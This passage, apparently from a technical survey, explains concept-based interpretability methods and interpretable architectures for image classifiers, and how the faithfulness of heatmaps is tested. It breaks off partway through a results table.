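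Methods that try to identify the features driving recognition examine a layer's activations, the numbers it produces for an image. In a layer with 768 feature maps, each position has 768 numbers, which define a point in a 768-dimensional space. Most concept methods assume that a concept such as "spoked" corresponds to a direction in this space, and that the concept is stronger the further a point lies in that direction. They differ in how they obtain the directions and how they measure the effect on the class score.

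### Directions from labelled examples

In TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, the user chooses the concept. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, describe these steps:

1. The user collects pictures of the concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random pictures. Thirty pictures per concept were enough in some cases.
2. A linear classifier learns to separate the activations of the two sets in a chosen layer. The direction perpendicular to its boundary is the concept vector v.
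3. For every image of a class, such as "zebra", the software computes how fast the class score S rises when the activations a move in that direction, which is ∇S(a) · v.
4. The TCAV score is the share of these images for which the result is positive.

Random pictures also produce a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with new random pictures, typically 500 times. They keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, "striped" passed this test for zebras, but "dotted" failed despite its high score. The method also linked "red" to fire engines, "arms" to dumbbells and "female" to aprons, although none of these concepts was a label in the training data.

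"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" checked TCAV scores against a known answer, using four networks trained on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture. The captions were wrong at a different rate for each network. Testing the networks on pictures without captions showed how much each one relied on the text. All four recognised cabs mainly from the picture, but their use of the caption for cucumbers varied, and the TCAV scores followed this pattern. Fifty people tried to judge from heatmaps made with integrated gradients and SmoothGrad whether the picture or the caption mattered more. They were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

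The TCAV score is the fraction of images in which strengthening a concept would raise the class score, by any amount, so a concept with a tiny positive effect in every image gets the maximum of 1.0. Because it is based on gradients, it also measures the model's sensitivity to the concept rather than the concept's contribution to the output. A zebra photograph can therefore count as positive for "striped" even if its stripes are barely visible.

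The direction may also capture whatever else the example pictures have in common, so a direction that a user names "CEO" may be measuring suits. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" direction, pinstripes came first, probably because the example pictures showed people in suits.

### Concepts as a dictionary

TCAV can only test concepts that someone has thought of. Dictionary learning instead looks for directions that recur in the activations themselves. It approximates each activation as a sum:

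a ≈ u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₖvₖ

The directions v₁ to vₖ form the dictionary and are the same for every image. The amounts u₁ to uₖ describe one image, or one position in it. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that several existing methods solve this problem under different constraints:

- K-means clustering allows only one concept per activation.
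- Principal component analysis (PCA) makes the directions perpendicular and permits negative amounts.
- Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) requires every number to be zero or more, so concepts can only add to each other.
- A sparse autoencoder computes the amounts with a small neural network and keeps most of them at or near zero.

On the last layer of ResNet-50, PCA had the lowest reconstruction error, 0.54 relative to the activations, against 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for k-means. But its directions changed most when Fel, Boutin and colleagues computed them from different sets of images. PCA can also miss a concept that is present in every image, such as the head in pictures of dogs, because it finds the directions in which the images vary. The researchers preferred NMF as a compromise, although its error of 0.57 means that its concepts leave much of the activation unexplained.

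The dictionary is easiest to connect to the class score at the layer just before it, where many networks compute the score as a weighted sum of the activations, S = b + w · a. Inserting the dictionary gives

S ≈ b + u₁(w · v₁) + … + uₖ(w · vₖ)

A concept's contribution is therefore its amount times the effect of one unit of it. Suppose a photograph of a cyclist has the activation (3, 3, 2), the weights for "cyclist" are (1, 0.5, −1) and the constant b is 0.5. The score is 3 + 1.5 − 2 + 0.5 = 3.0, and a dictionary with three concepts might split it like this:

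| Concept | Direction | Amount | Effect of one unit | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spoked wheel | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Wheel on a zebra crossing | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| White stripes | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

With the constant included, the contributions add up to 3.0. But the split is not unique, because the second direction, "wheel on a zebra crossing", is the sum of the other two. Three units of "spoked wheel" and two of "white stripes" give the same activation, and "spoked wheel" then contributes 4.5. One unit of "spoked wheel" and two of "wheel on a zebra crossing" also give it, but "spoked wheel" then contributes only 1.5. Both alternatives use two concepts, so a preference for few concepts doesn't determine which to choose. Such overlaps are unavoidable when a dictionary has more directions than the activation has numbers, as those of sparse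 autoencoders usually do.

Measuring importance at this layer is simple, though, once the dictionary and the amounts are fixed. Fel, Boutin and colleagues proved that gradient × input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE, applied to concepts instead of pixels, all find the best order for removing concepts one by one. In earlier layers the score isn't a plain sum of concepts, so the guarantee doesn't hold.

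In their analysis of the class "lemon", the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90 per cent of the images, and the network also labelled an orange as a lemon because of its peel. A concept can be prominent in the activations without affecting the label. For example, "grass" may be needed to describe a photograph of a St Bernard, but not to recognise the dog.

### CRAFT

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) builds a complete explanation method on non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). The method collects images that the model assigns to one class, including those it misclassifies, cuts them into crops and factorises the crops' activations into concepts. A person can then guess each concept's name from the crops where it is strongest. For "chain saw", a ResNet-50 had concepts that looked like the engine and the blade, but also a human head, vegetation, jeans and a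 tree trunk.

To measure importance, CRAFT multiplies the amounts by random numbers between 0 and 1 and records how much the class score varies. A concept's total Sobol index is the share of this variation that remains, on average, when only that concept varies. It includes effects that the concept has in combination with others. If the score is a plain sum, the index is the concept's squared contribution divided by the sum of all the squared contributions. For the contributions 3.0, 0.5 and −1.0 in the table, the indices are 0.88, 0.02 and 0.10. The indices are never negative, so they don't show that white stripes count against "cyclist".

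CRAFT also traces each concept back to the pixels, which gives a separate heatmap for each concept. In one example, the network classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". The two most influential concepts were ones that Fel, Picard and colleagues called "dirt" and "ski pants", which people often wear when shovelling snow. An ordinary heatmap of the astronaut did not reveal these concepts.

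When a concept looks like a mixture of unrelated things, CRAFT takes the tenth of the crops in which the concept is strongest and factorises their activations from an earlier layer, which splits it into sub-concepts. In a test of coherence, people saw five crops from the same class, one of which belonged to a different concept. Machine-learning experts found the odd one out 70 per cent of the time and other people 61 per cent, while guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. For sub-concepts, the figures rose to 75 and 67 per cent, though the experts' improvement could be due to chance. People can therefore see a common theme in most groups of crops, but the model may be responding to something else that the crops share.

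### Relevance through chosen filters

Concept relevance propagation (CRP), by Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, needs no new dictionary because it treats each filter of the network as a concept. It extends layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back from layer to layer. At a chosen layer, CRP keeps only the relevance that flows through selected filters:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ if unit j belongs to a selected filter, and 0 otherwise

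Here zᵢⱼ is the amount that input i adds to the sum zⱼ of unit j. The result is a heatmap of one filter's contribution to one class score, and the sum of the heatmap's values gives the size of that contribution. Computing the heatmap takes about as long as one backward pass.

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues show what a filter stands for by selecting the images in which it had the highest relevance. Most people select the images with the highest activation, but a filter can respond strongly to something the network doesn't use to recognise the class. For the northern flicker, the most relevant filters responded to a dotted texture on the body. Others responded to red spots and black eyes on the head, and the filter for red spots also responded to a red strip in the tail.

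Filters with similar activations can have opposite effects. For example, four filters in a VGG-16 network all responded to buttons and keys. In a photograph of a remote control, the two filters for round buttons had positive relevance for the correct class and the one for rectangular laptop keys had negative relevance. In a photograph of a laptop, the signs were nearly reversed.

The same method revealed filters that responded to a watermark in a photograph of a safe. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues set the 20 most relevant filters to zero one after another and tracked the network's confidence. The filters had helped the network recognise the safe, but it could still do so without them. One of these filters also responded to a puma's whiskers and to spiders' webs, which are legitimate evidence for those classes. Calling it the "watermark filter" would therefore be misleading, and deleting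 it might make the network worse at recognising pumas.

Summing the relevance per filter gives a profile of the features behind a prediction. In *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) compare such profiles with typical ones to find outliers. The amounts in a dictionary can be used similarly, for instance to monitor a runway-recognition model.

### Sparse autoencoders

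The puma's whiskers and the watermark ended up in one filter, and this is common. A network may represent more features than it has filters by giving each feature a direction that involves many filters, an idea known as superposition. Sparse autoencoders try to recover these directions. In the simplest version, an encoder turns the activation a into a much longer list of amounts z, and a decoder rebuilds the activation:

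z = max(0, Ea + c), a ≈ Dz + d

The columns of D are the dictionary. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the amounts, and this penalty pushes most of them towards zero. Another version, TopK, keeps only a fixed number of the largest amounts.

Finding features that look meaningful is easier than showing that they drive recognition. *SALVE* (2025) reports class-specific features in both a convolutional network and a vision transformer. However, the heatmaps for two of them cover a whole church and a whole springer spaniel, which adds little to the class label. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats each feature as a hypothesis to be tested by changing the feature.

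*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) ran such a test on a ConvNeXt network that sorted photographs of aircraft into 70 families with 92.2 per cent accuracy. The autoencoder split the 768 activations at each of 49 positions into 8,192 possible features. Sharma chose eight that resembled parts such as landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings, and took the 50 image patches where each feature had the highest activation. Sharma then either blurred those patches or left the photograph intact and set the feature to zero inside the network.

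| Change | Fall in the correct class score | Labels that changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blur the feature's strongest patch | 0.478 | 1.5% |
| Blur a random patch | 0.080 | 0.5% |
| Blur 3 by 3 patches around the strongest | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blur 3 by 3 patches elsewhere | 1.074 | 4.5% |
| Switch the feature off at one position | 0.007 | 0% |
| Switch the feature off everywhere | 0.098 | 0% |
| Switch a random feature off everywhere | 0.000 | 0% |

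The features mark places that matter, since blurring those places harms recognition far more than blurring others. But switching a feature off has only about a fiftieth of the effect of blurring the area around it. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a blurred area of 3 by 3 patches covers up to 18 per cent of the grid and disturbs many features at once. The tiny effect at one position is also unsurprising, because the network then immediately averages over all 49 positions. If several features encode landing gear, removing one leaves the others in place. Sharma suggests switching off groups of related features, which would test for this redundancy directly.

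The feature names are also uncertain. The 50 strongest patches for a "rear landing gear" feature all came from Boeing 737s, and some showed the area near the engine. The feature may stand for landing gear, the underside of a 737 or something else that these patches share. The study examined only eight hand-picked features from one network, so it can't show how common such cases are.

Other results suggest that the evidence for a label is usually spread over many features. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) reports ImageNet accuracy of 65.1 per cent with all 49,152 features on, 60.0 per cent with apparently only 50 on, and 10.9 per cent with one. With a standard autoencoder, 50 features gave only 34.9 per cent, so how widely the evidence appears to be spread depends on the dictionary as well as the network.

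### What activates a feature?

People usually name a feature after the patches where it is strongest. In a vision transformer this can be misleading, because self-attention moves information between patches. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) treat a feature's activation as the output to explain and compute which image patches produced it. One feature seemed to respond to an open mouth, but it also needed eyes and a nose, so they called it "roaring face". Inserting the patches chosen this way into an image restored a feature's activation better than inserting the patches where it had been strongest.

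A different approach is to change a feature and view the result as an image. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) does this with a decoder that turns a vision model's activations back into pictures. Strengthening a "wheel" feature might then produce more spokes or a darker tyre, a difference that a heatmap can't show. However, the decoder may add details that weren't in the activations, just as an inpainter may add wheels to a bicycle frame.

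Even a direction that exactly matches a feature can be useless for switching that feature off. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) studies a toy model whose true features are known. Under one setting, every matched direction in the dictionary pointed at a true feature, but the encoder doesn't necessarily activate a matched direction when its feature is present. If it doesn't, setting the direction's activation to zero changes nothing, and a user might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the feature.

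*Archetypal SAE* (2025) found that retraining an autoencoder often produces different features, and proposed tying the dictionary more closely to real activations to fix this. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) disputes that this works. It argues that the dictionaries from different runs looked alike because each run started from the same directions, and that directions close to the average activation look similar under the chosen measure regardless of training. Until this is settled, a feature found in only one training run is weak evidence about the network.

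### Patches that add up: BagNets

All of these methods analyse a network after training. Other researchers have designed networks that compute their score as a sum over readable parts, so the explanation is part of the calculation.

BagNets, which Brendel and Bethge introduced in 2019, are the simplest example. They are a variant of ResNet-50 in which each position in the last layer can depend on only a small square of the image, 33 by 33 pixels in the largest version. The model computes class scores for each square and averages them to get the scores for the whole image. As in the class activation maps of Zhou and colleagues, each class score can be split exactly by position, but in a BagNet each position corresponds to a small part of the image.

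The restriction lowers accuracy. The correct class was among the network's top five guesses for 87.6 per cent of ImageNet photographs, compared with about 93 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50. A BagNet also ignores how the parts are arranged, so moving the squares around would hardly change its score as long as each one stayed intact.

The explanation still shows only which places matter, although the places are smaller. A square 33 pixels wide can contain spokes, rubber and a bit of road, and the calculation inside the square is as opaque as in any other network. But small squares make some shortcuts easy to spot. For example, squares showing fingers against a greenish background counted as evidence for "tench", a fish that anglers often hold up in photos. How far ordinary networks also rely on local texture is a separate question.

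### Prototype networks

ProtoPNet, also from 2019, compares parts of a photograph with parts of training images. It learns several prototypes for each class, typically ten, and ties each one to a patch of a real training image. For a new photograph, the network finds the patch most similar to each prototype and adds up the similarities sⱼ with weights wⱼ:

S = Σⱼ wⱼsⱼ

An explanation might read "this wheel looks like that wheel, which adds 2.4 to the cyclist score". The contributions from all the prototypes add up exactly to the score. On a standard dataset of 200 bird species, the design was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary versions of the same networks.

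Saying that one patch "looks" like another can mislead, because the network measures similarity between its own activations, and two patches can be close there for reasons a person wouldn't see. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that faint noise or image compression can change the matches even though the photograph looks the same. The box drawn around a matching patch is also approximate, for the same reason that a class activation map is.

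Nauta and colleagues addressed part of this problem by changing the colour, shape, texture or contrast of an image and measuring how much each change affected a match. This can show that a wheel prototype responds to the spokes and not to the colour of the tyre. But the method tests one property at a time, and the altered images may be unlike those the network was trained on. Other successors changed the prototypes themselves. Deformable ProtoPNet, for example, lets the pieces of a prototype move relative to each other. This helps it match birds in different poses but doesn't make the similarity measure easier to understand.

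### Concept bottlenecks

In a concept bottleneck model, the class score is often a weighted sum of the named concepts, so each concept's contribution to the score is exact and easy to inspect. A user can also correct a wrongly predicted concept, for example by changing "spoked wheel" from absent to present, and see how the label changes.

How much accuracy the design loses depends on how the model is trained. Koh and colleagues tested it in 2020 on bird photographs with 112 labelled attributes. An ordinary network had an error rate of 17.5 per cent, compared with 19.9 per cent for a model that learned the concepts and classes together and about 24 per cent for one that learned them separately.

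Joint training gives the better result, but it may make the concept values misleading. If the concepts can take any value between 0 and 1, the model can learn to encode extra information in small differences. A value of 0.8 for "spoked wheel" might then mean "wheel with a rider on top", and 0.7 "wheel of a parked bicycle". Separate training removes the incentive for this but lowers accuracy. It still doesn't ensure that the model detects the concept from the right evidence, because a model that has seen spokes mostly under riders may infer spokes from a rider.

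Newer bottlenecks take their concepts from a sparse autoencoder, which avoids labelling the training images but requires finding the right names for the concepts afterwards. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) shows that sparse autoencoders and bottlenecks trained on labelled concepts both describe an activation by non-negative amounts of a set of directions. They differ mainly in whether people or the data determine those directions.

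### B-cos networks

In prototype networks and concept bottlenecks, only the last step is a readable sum. B-cos networks extend the sum all the way to the pixels. They have no added constants, and each unit multiplies its usual weighted sum by a measure of how well the input x matches the weights w, scaled to length 1:

output = (w · x) × |cos(x, w)|ᴮ⁻¹

The cosine is 1 when the input exactly matches the pattern of the weights and 0 when the two are unrelated. With B above 1, a unit gives a high output only if its weights resemble the input, so training tends to produce weights that look like parts of objects.

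For a given photograph, the cosine is a fixed number, so each layer acts as a table of weights. Multiplying these tables gives one table, W(x), for the entire network, and the class scores are exactly W(x) times the pixels. The networks' designers report similar ImageNet accuracy to ordinary networks of the same type.

The sum is exact, but W(x) changes with the photograph, so a pixel's contribution is not the same as the effect of removing it. For example, a unit with B = 2, weights (1, 0) and input (3, 4) has a weighted sum of 3 and a cosine of 3/5, so its output is 1.8. The explanation attributes all of that output to the first input and none to the second. Yet changing the second input to 0 raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3, so the second input was reducing the output despite its contribution of zero.

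### FaCT

A B-cos heatmap shows which places drive the recognition, but not which features. To identify the features, *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) puts a TopK sparse autoencoder inside a trained B-cos network and passes only the autoencoder's reconstruction to the later layers. With an ordinary dictionary, whatever the concepts miss can still affect the label, but here it never reaches the class score, so the score is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions. The autoencoder also has no bias terms, so each concept's activation is exactly the sum of the pixels' contributions.

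This works at several layers of the network. For a school bus, an early-layer concept for the colour yellow contributed 4.3 per cent of the score, and a late-layer concept for wheels also contributed. The wheel concept is shared with other vehicles because FaCT has one dictionary for all classes. Shared concepts also help to explain errors. When the network misclassified basketball as volleyball, concepts that looked like a ball, jerseys and limbs had supported both labels.

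Accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than 3 percentage points compared with the original B-cos networks. To test the contributions, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted concepts in order of importance. The class score and accuracy dropped faster when they ranked concepts by FaCT's contributions than when they used gradients or Sobol indices. This supports the ranking of the concepts more than the exact size of their contributions, because deleting a concept also changes the weights in FaCT.

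Removing only a few concepts from a middle layer made accuracy collapse. These concepts contributed to every decision, whatever the image showed. An exact sum of contributions can therefore give a large share to concepts that help the network function but explain little about why it chose "cyclist". When the concepts common to every decision were protected from deletion, FaCT's ranking still did better than the others.

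Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also measured whether a concept highlights similar things in different images, using the features of another vision model, DINOv2, to measure similarity. FaCT's concepts scored 0.37, compared with 0.09 for the individual channels of the B-cos network. In a user study, 38 volunteers also found the concepts easier to interpret than the channels. Adding heatmaps raised the average rating of early-layer concepts by about half a point out of five. For example, few people could tell without a heatmap that one concept stood for upward curves.

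None of this establishes what the concepts should be called. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues described two of the concepts in the basketball photograph as "person with shirt" and "limbs". An automatic method that matches concepts to common English words labelled them "rugby" and "flexible". Each concept contributes the same amount to the score under either name. To find out which name fits, someone would have to show the network bare limbs outside sport, and sports scenes with the limbs hidden, and see which images activate the concept.

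## Does a heatmap show what the model really used?

Researchers have no correct heatmap to compare against, so they test whether a heatmap behaves as a faithful one should, for example by changing when the model changes. Each of these tests can give misleading results.

### Scrambling what the model has learned

If a heatmap explains a trained network, it should change when the network loses what it learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the class scores and working down through the layers, and compared each new heatmap with the original. In another test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of the labels. This network had learned no real connection between images and labels, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network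 trained on the correct labels. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both tests to detectors.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided backpropagation's heatmaps barely changed even when all the weights were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that traces outlines and needs no training. Integrated gradients and gradient × input had mixed results. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers were randomised, because both methods multiply by the pixel values, so the photograph shows through. But the signs of the attributions no longer matched the original. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also reports that the rank correlation for integrated gradients fell to about zero once the last layer was random.

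Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result depends on the task. A handwritten digit on a black background is the only thing in the picture, so it may be reasonable for both a trained and an untrained network to respond to it. They therefore built tasks with two candidates to highlight. In one, each image showed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this test because it highlighted the relevant photograph for the trained network and both photographs for an untrained one. The test doesn't address the other complaint about the method, that its maps for "cat" and "dog" in one photograph were nearly identical, because a method can respond to the network's weights and still ignore the class.

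Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two faults in the weight test. First, it favours noisy methods. They appear very sensitive to the weights because the usual measure of similarity between two heatmaps includes their covariance, which is zero on average if one of them is random. Second, the test leaves the lower layers trained when it randomises the upper ones. If the lower layers ignore the surface of a lake, the score can't depend on it, so a faithful heatmap should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. In a ResNet, connections that skip layers also carry the signal around the randomised part, and the class scores stayed correlated with the originals. When Binder and colleagues blurred regions and tracked the output, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did clearly better than plain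 gradients and integrated gradients, although guided backpropagation does badly on the weight test.

More recent methods mostly pass the weight test, so it no longer distinguishes them. In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) explained the decisions of VideoMamba, a video classifier that reads the patches of a clip one after another while updating a running summary. After they randomised all the weights, every method's maps had a correlation below 0.1 with the originals. Comparing maps for different classes distinguished the methods better. Layer-CAM's maps for the predicted class and for a randomly chosen class correlated at 0.70 to 0.77, so most of what they highlight has little to do with the class being explained. For READ, the researchers' own method, and for a version of LRP adapted to VideoMamba, the correlation stayed between -0.14 and 0.14.

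Heatmaps for two classes can legitimately be somewhat similar when the classes share evidence. On one dataset, the maps for the predicted class and the runner-up had a correlation of 0.70 with LRP and 0.45 with READ. Integrated gradients had the lowest correlations on that dataset, 0.01 in the weight test and 0.32 between classes, but it was also the worst of the four methods at ranking the regions that affected the output. Noise in its maps would explain both the low correlations and the poor ranking.

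### Deletion and insertion curves

The most common tests change the image instead of the model. They remove or restore pixels in order of their heatmap ranking and plot the model's output. If the ranking is faithful, the area under the curve should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

The cyclist model with four parts is small enough to work this out by hand. Wheels add 2 to its score, the frame 1 and the road 1, and wheels and rider together add 3 more, for a total of 7. Suppose that a heatmap ranks the wheels first, then the rider, the frame and the road. Removing the parts in this order gives scores of 7, 2, 2, 1 and 0. Each step removes a quarter of the parts, so the deletion area is

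¼ × [(7 + 2)/2 + (2 + 2)/2 + (2 + 1)/2 + (1 + 0)/2] = 2.125

or 0.30 as a share of the full score of 7. Other rankings give other areas:

| Ranking | Scores during deletion | Deletion area | Scores during insertion | Insertion area |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wheels, rider, frame, road | 7, 2, 2, 1, 0 | 0.30 | 0, 2, 5, 6, 7 | 0.59 |
| Wheels, frame, road, rider | 7, 2, 1, 0, 0 | 0.23 | 0, 2, 3, 4, 7 | 0.45 |
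| Road, frame, rider, wheels | 7, 6, 5, 2, 0 | 0.59 | 0, 1, 2, 2, 7 | 0.30 |

The ranking that starts with the road does poorly on both tests, but the best position for the rider depends on the test. The insertion area is largest when the rider comes second, as in the Shapley ranking, while the deletion area is smallest when the rider comes last, because the rider adds nothing once the wheels are gone. The scores are exact and no picture looks unnatural in this example, so the conflict comes entirely from the interaction between the wheels and the rider.

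The areas mean little without a control. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) compared Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++ on 200 photographs of hand signs, and used a random ranking of the pixels as a control. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights the positions in each feature map separately.

| Ranking | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Confidence lost when the map masks the image |
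| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.211 | 0.605 | not measured |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 | 97.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 | 53.7% |

Even a random pixel order achieves an insertion score of 0.605, probably because the hand becomes recognisable long before the picture is complete. The Grad-CAM++ maps were compact spots on the fingers, and they were less faithful than the Grad-CAM maps, which covered the whole hand and a little beyond. Ahmed and Syfullah conclude that the network gathers evidence from the whole hand. The last column exaggerates the difference between the methods, since a broader map leaves more of the photograph visible. But deletion and insertion use only the order of the pixels, and they also favour Grad-CAM.

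All these scores depend on what replaces a removed pixel, because the damage itself can lower the model's output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) replaced pixels in 32-by-32-pixel photographs with the average colour or random colours. They found that such details can significantly change the scores, that the scores can be unreliable for individual heatmaps, and that the metrics they compared didn't measure the same property. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) report the same trends whether they replaced pixels with black, blur or noise. The two findings are compatible, because a method's average score over a dataset can be stable even if its scores for individual heatmaps are not.

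Some models can be tested without filling the gaps left by removed patches. VideoMamba reads patches as tokens, so Trędowicz and colleagues could make it skip the removed ones. They also ran the usual test, filling the gaps with the clip's average colour. Weakening one of READ's clean-up steps generally improved its spatial scores when the gaps were filled but lowered them when the model skipped the patches. Tuning a method on one version of the test may therefore lower its scores on the other.

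Greedy search and similar methods also have an advantage on the insertion test because they optimise what it measures. In the cyclist example, such a search would choose the wheels and then the rider, which is the best possible insertion order. These methods need to be evaluated with a test they did not optimise for, such as a network with a planted shortcut.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues addressed the problem of unfamiliar images in 2019 with ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They computed a heatmap for every training image, blanked out the highest-ranked pixels and trained a new network on the result. The damaged images are familiar to the new network, so if its accuracy is low, the missing pixels probably carried information about the class.

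Even with 90 per cent of the pixels removed at random, a retrained network still classified more than 60 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly. So if accuracy collapses when pixels are removed without retraining, the remaining pixels may still contain enough information to classify the image. Removing the pixels chosen by plain gradients, guided backpropagation or integrated gradients lowered accuracy no more than random removal did. Removing those chosen by a version of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients before averaging them lowered it more.

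However, ROAR measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, not what the original network used. Suppose the original recognises cyclists only by their wheels, and the heatmaps correctly highlight the wheels. Once the wheels are removed, the new network may learn to recognise cyclists by their helmets and do just as well, so the heatmaps score badly even though they were correct. A blank area in the shape of a bicycle can also reveal the class. ROAR also needs a lot of computation and, as Tomsett and colleagues point out, can grade only a method as a whole, not an individual heatmap.

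### Pointing and overlap scores

Comparing a heatmap with a box that someone has drawn around the object takes much less work. The pointing score is the share of images in which the heatmap's brightest point falls inside the box. Overlap scores are the intersection over union (IoU) of the box and the highlighted region, and energy scores are the share of positive attribution inside the box.

Trędowicz and colleagues included two controls that use neither the video nor the model: a random map and a fixed blob in the centre of the frame. The boxes in their clips mark hands and the objects they handle. The last column of the table gives the insertion area minus the deletion area on clips from the same dataset.

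| Map | Brightest point in a box | Overlap | Insertion minus deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.19 | −0.031 |
| Central blob | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.101 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.281 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.205 |
| READ | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.364 |
| LRP, adapted | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.451 |

The blob beats Layer-CAM and integrated gradients on overlap and nearly matches READ. It also beats Layer-CAM on pointing, where it ties with integrated gradients. As in the HiLRP tests, a map can score well without explaining anything when objects are centred. The blob does much worse in the last column, where position alone helps less.

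A dataset with objects scattered all over the frame would remove this advantage, but heatmaps would still score well for looking plausible. For the network that recognised clothes by a coloured square, a perfectly faithful heatmap would highlight only the square and score zero. Pointing and overlap scores are better evidence when researchers know which part of the image the model must have used, as in Yona and Greenfeld's pairs of photographs.

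### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses software that can remove part of a bird and still produce a normal picture. The software renders 50 artificial species, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail, chosen from 2,592 possible combinations. It can leave out the beak and render the rest of the bird as usual, with no grey patch. The 50,000 training images also include birds with missing parts, each labelled with every species that has all the remaining parts. A bird without a beak is therefore a familiar input for the network.

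Removing one part at a time and recording the fall in the class score gives an importance for each part. Hesse and colleagues add up a heatmap's attribution over each part and compute the correlation with these measured values. They also check the following:

- **Sufficient parts.** Some subsets of parts are enough to identify a species. A network with nearly perfect accuracy must use at least one such subset, so the explanation should highlight all the parts in one of them.
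- **Preserving and deleting.** Keeping only the highlighted parts should preserve the label, and removing them should change it.
- **Contrast.** Explanations for two species should highlight the parts specific to each.
- **Background.** Removing background objects should hardly affect the score. Otherwise a network that responds to everything would make a heatmap that highlights everything look good.

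The comparison uses parts rather than pixels, so it also works for prototype networks and other explanations that aren't heatmaps. Hesse and colleagues applied it to 24 combinations of network and method. They warn that there may be no single correct way to turn an explanation into part scores, so comparisons between different types of explanation need caution.

The measured importances aren't exactly the true ones either. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that removing single parts treats the model as if it processed each part separately. In the cyclist example, an explanation method that removes single parts would match the measured importances perfectly because it makes the same measurement. Shapley values are just as defensible, but their correlation with the measured importances would be only 0.95.

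Results on artificial birds may also not carry over to street scenes, where evidence such as haze isn't divided into parts. Hesse and colleagues did try real backgrounds and textured parts, but found that the results stayed largely the same because the networks learned to ignore these changes.

### Tests for other questions

The deletion metric for "sports car" measures only the evidence for that class. A user may instead want to know why the model chose "sports car" over "convertible", or what made it recognise a car at all. The answers can differ. For example, the rider supports "cyclist" but counts against "cyclist rather than pedestrian". In a paper published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026, Elisha and colleagues argue that the usual metrics neglect both contrast between classes and level of detail. They propose four metrics, each for a different question.

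For each question, a method must produce a matching heatmap. Elisha and colleagues then black out the 10 per cent of pixels that rank highest in the heatmap, then 20 per cent, and so on up to 90 per cent, and compute the area under a curve of the model's probabilities. Groups such as "car" come from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning.

| Metric | Question | Quantity measured as pixels disappear |
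| --- | --- | --- |
| Contrastive contrastivity score (CCS) | Why a sports car and not a convertible? | Probability of one class minus that of the other |
| Class group contrastivity (CGC) | Why a sports car and not another car? | Half the sum of the fall for "sports car" and the average rise for the other cars |
| Pointwise group score (PGS) | Why a car? | Average fall over all the classes of car |
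| Contrastive group score (CGS) | Why a car and not a truck? | Half the sum of the average fall for cars and the average rise for trucks |

For CCS, the heatmap marks the parts of the image that support "convertible" over "sports car", so removing them should increase the lead of "sports car". The formula doesn't subtract the lead "sports car" had before the removal, so a poor heatmap can still score high if the model was already confident in "sports car". This affects all methods equally on the same image.

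Elisha and colleagues tested five methods on convolutional networks and five on transformers, adapting them to the new questions where necessary. One of them, iterated integrated attributions (IIA), integrates gradients through several layers and appears in both groups. These are the results on ImageNet, where higher is better:

| Network and method | CCS | CGC | PGS | CGS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
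| ResNet-50: IIA | 25.07 | 5.38 | 46.17 | 36.4 |
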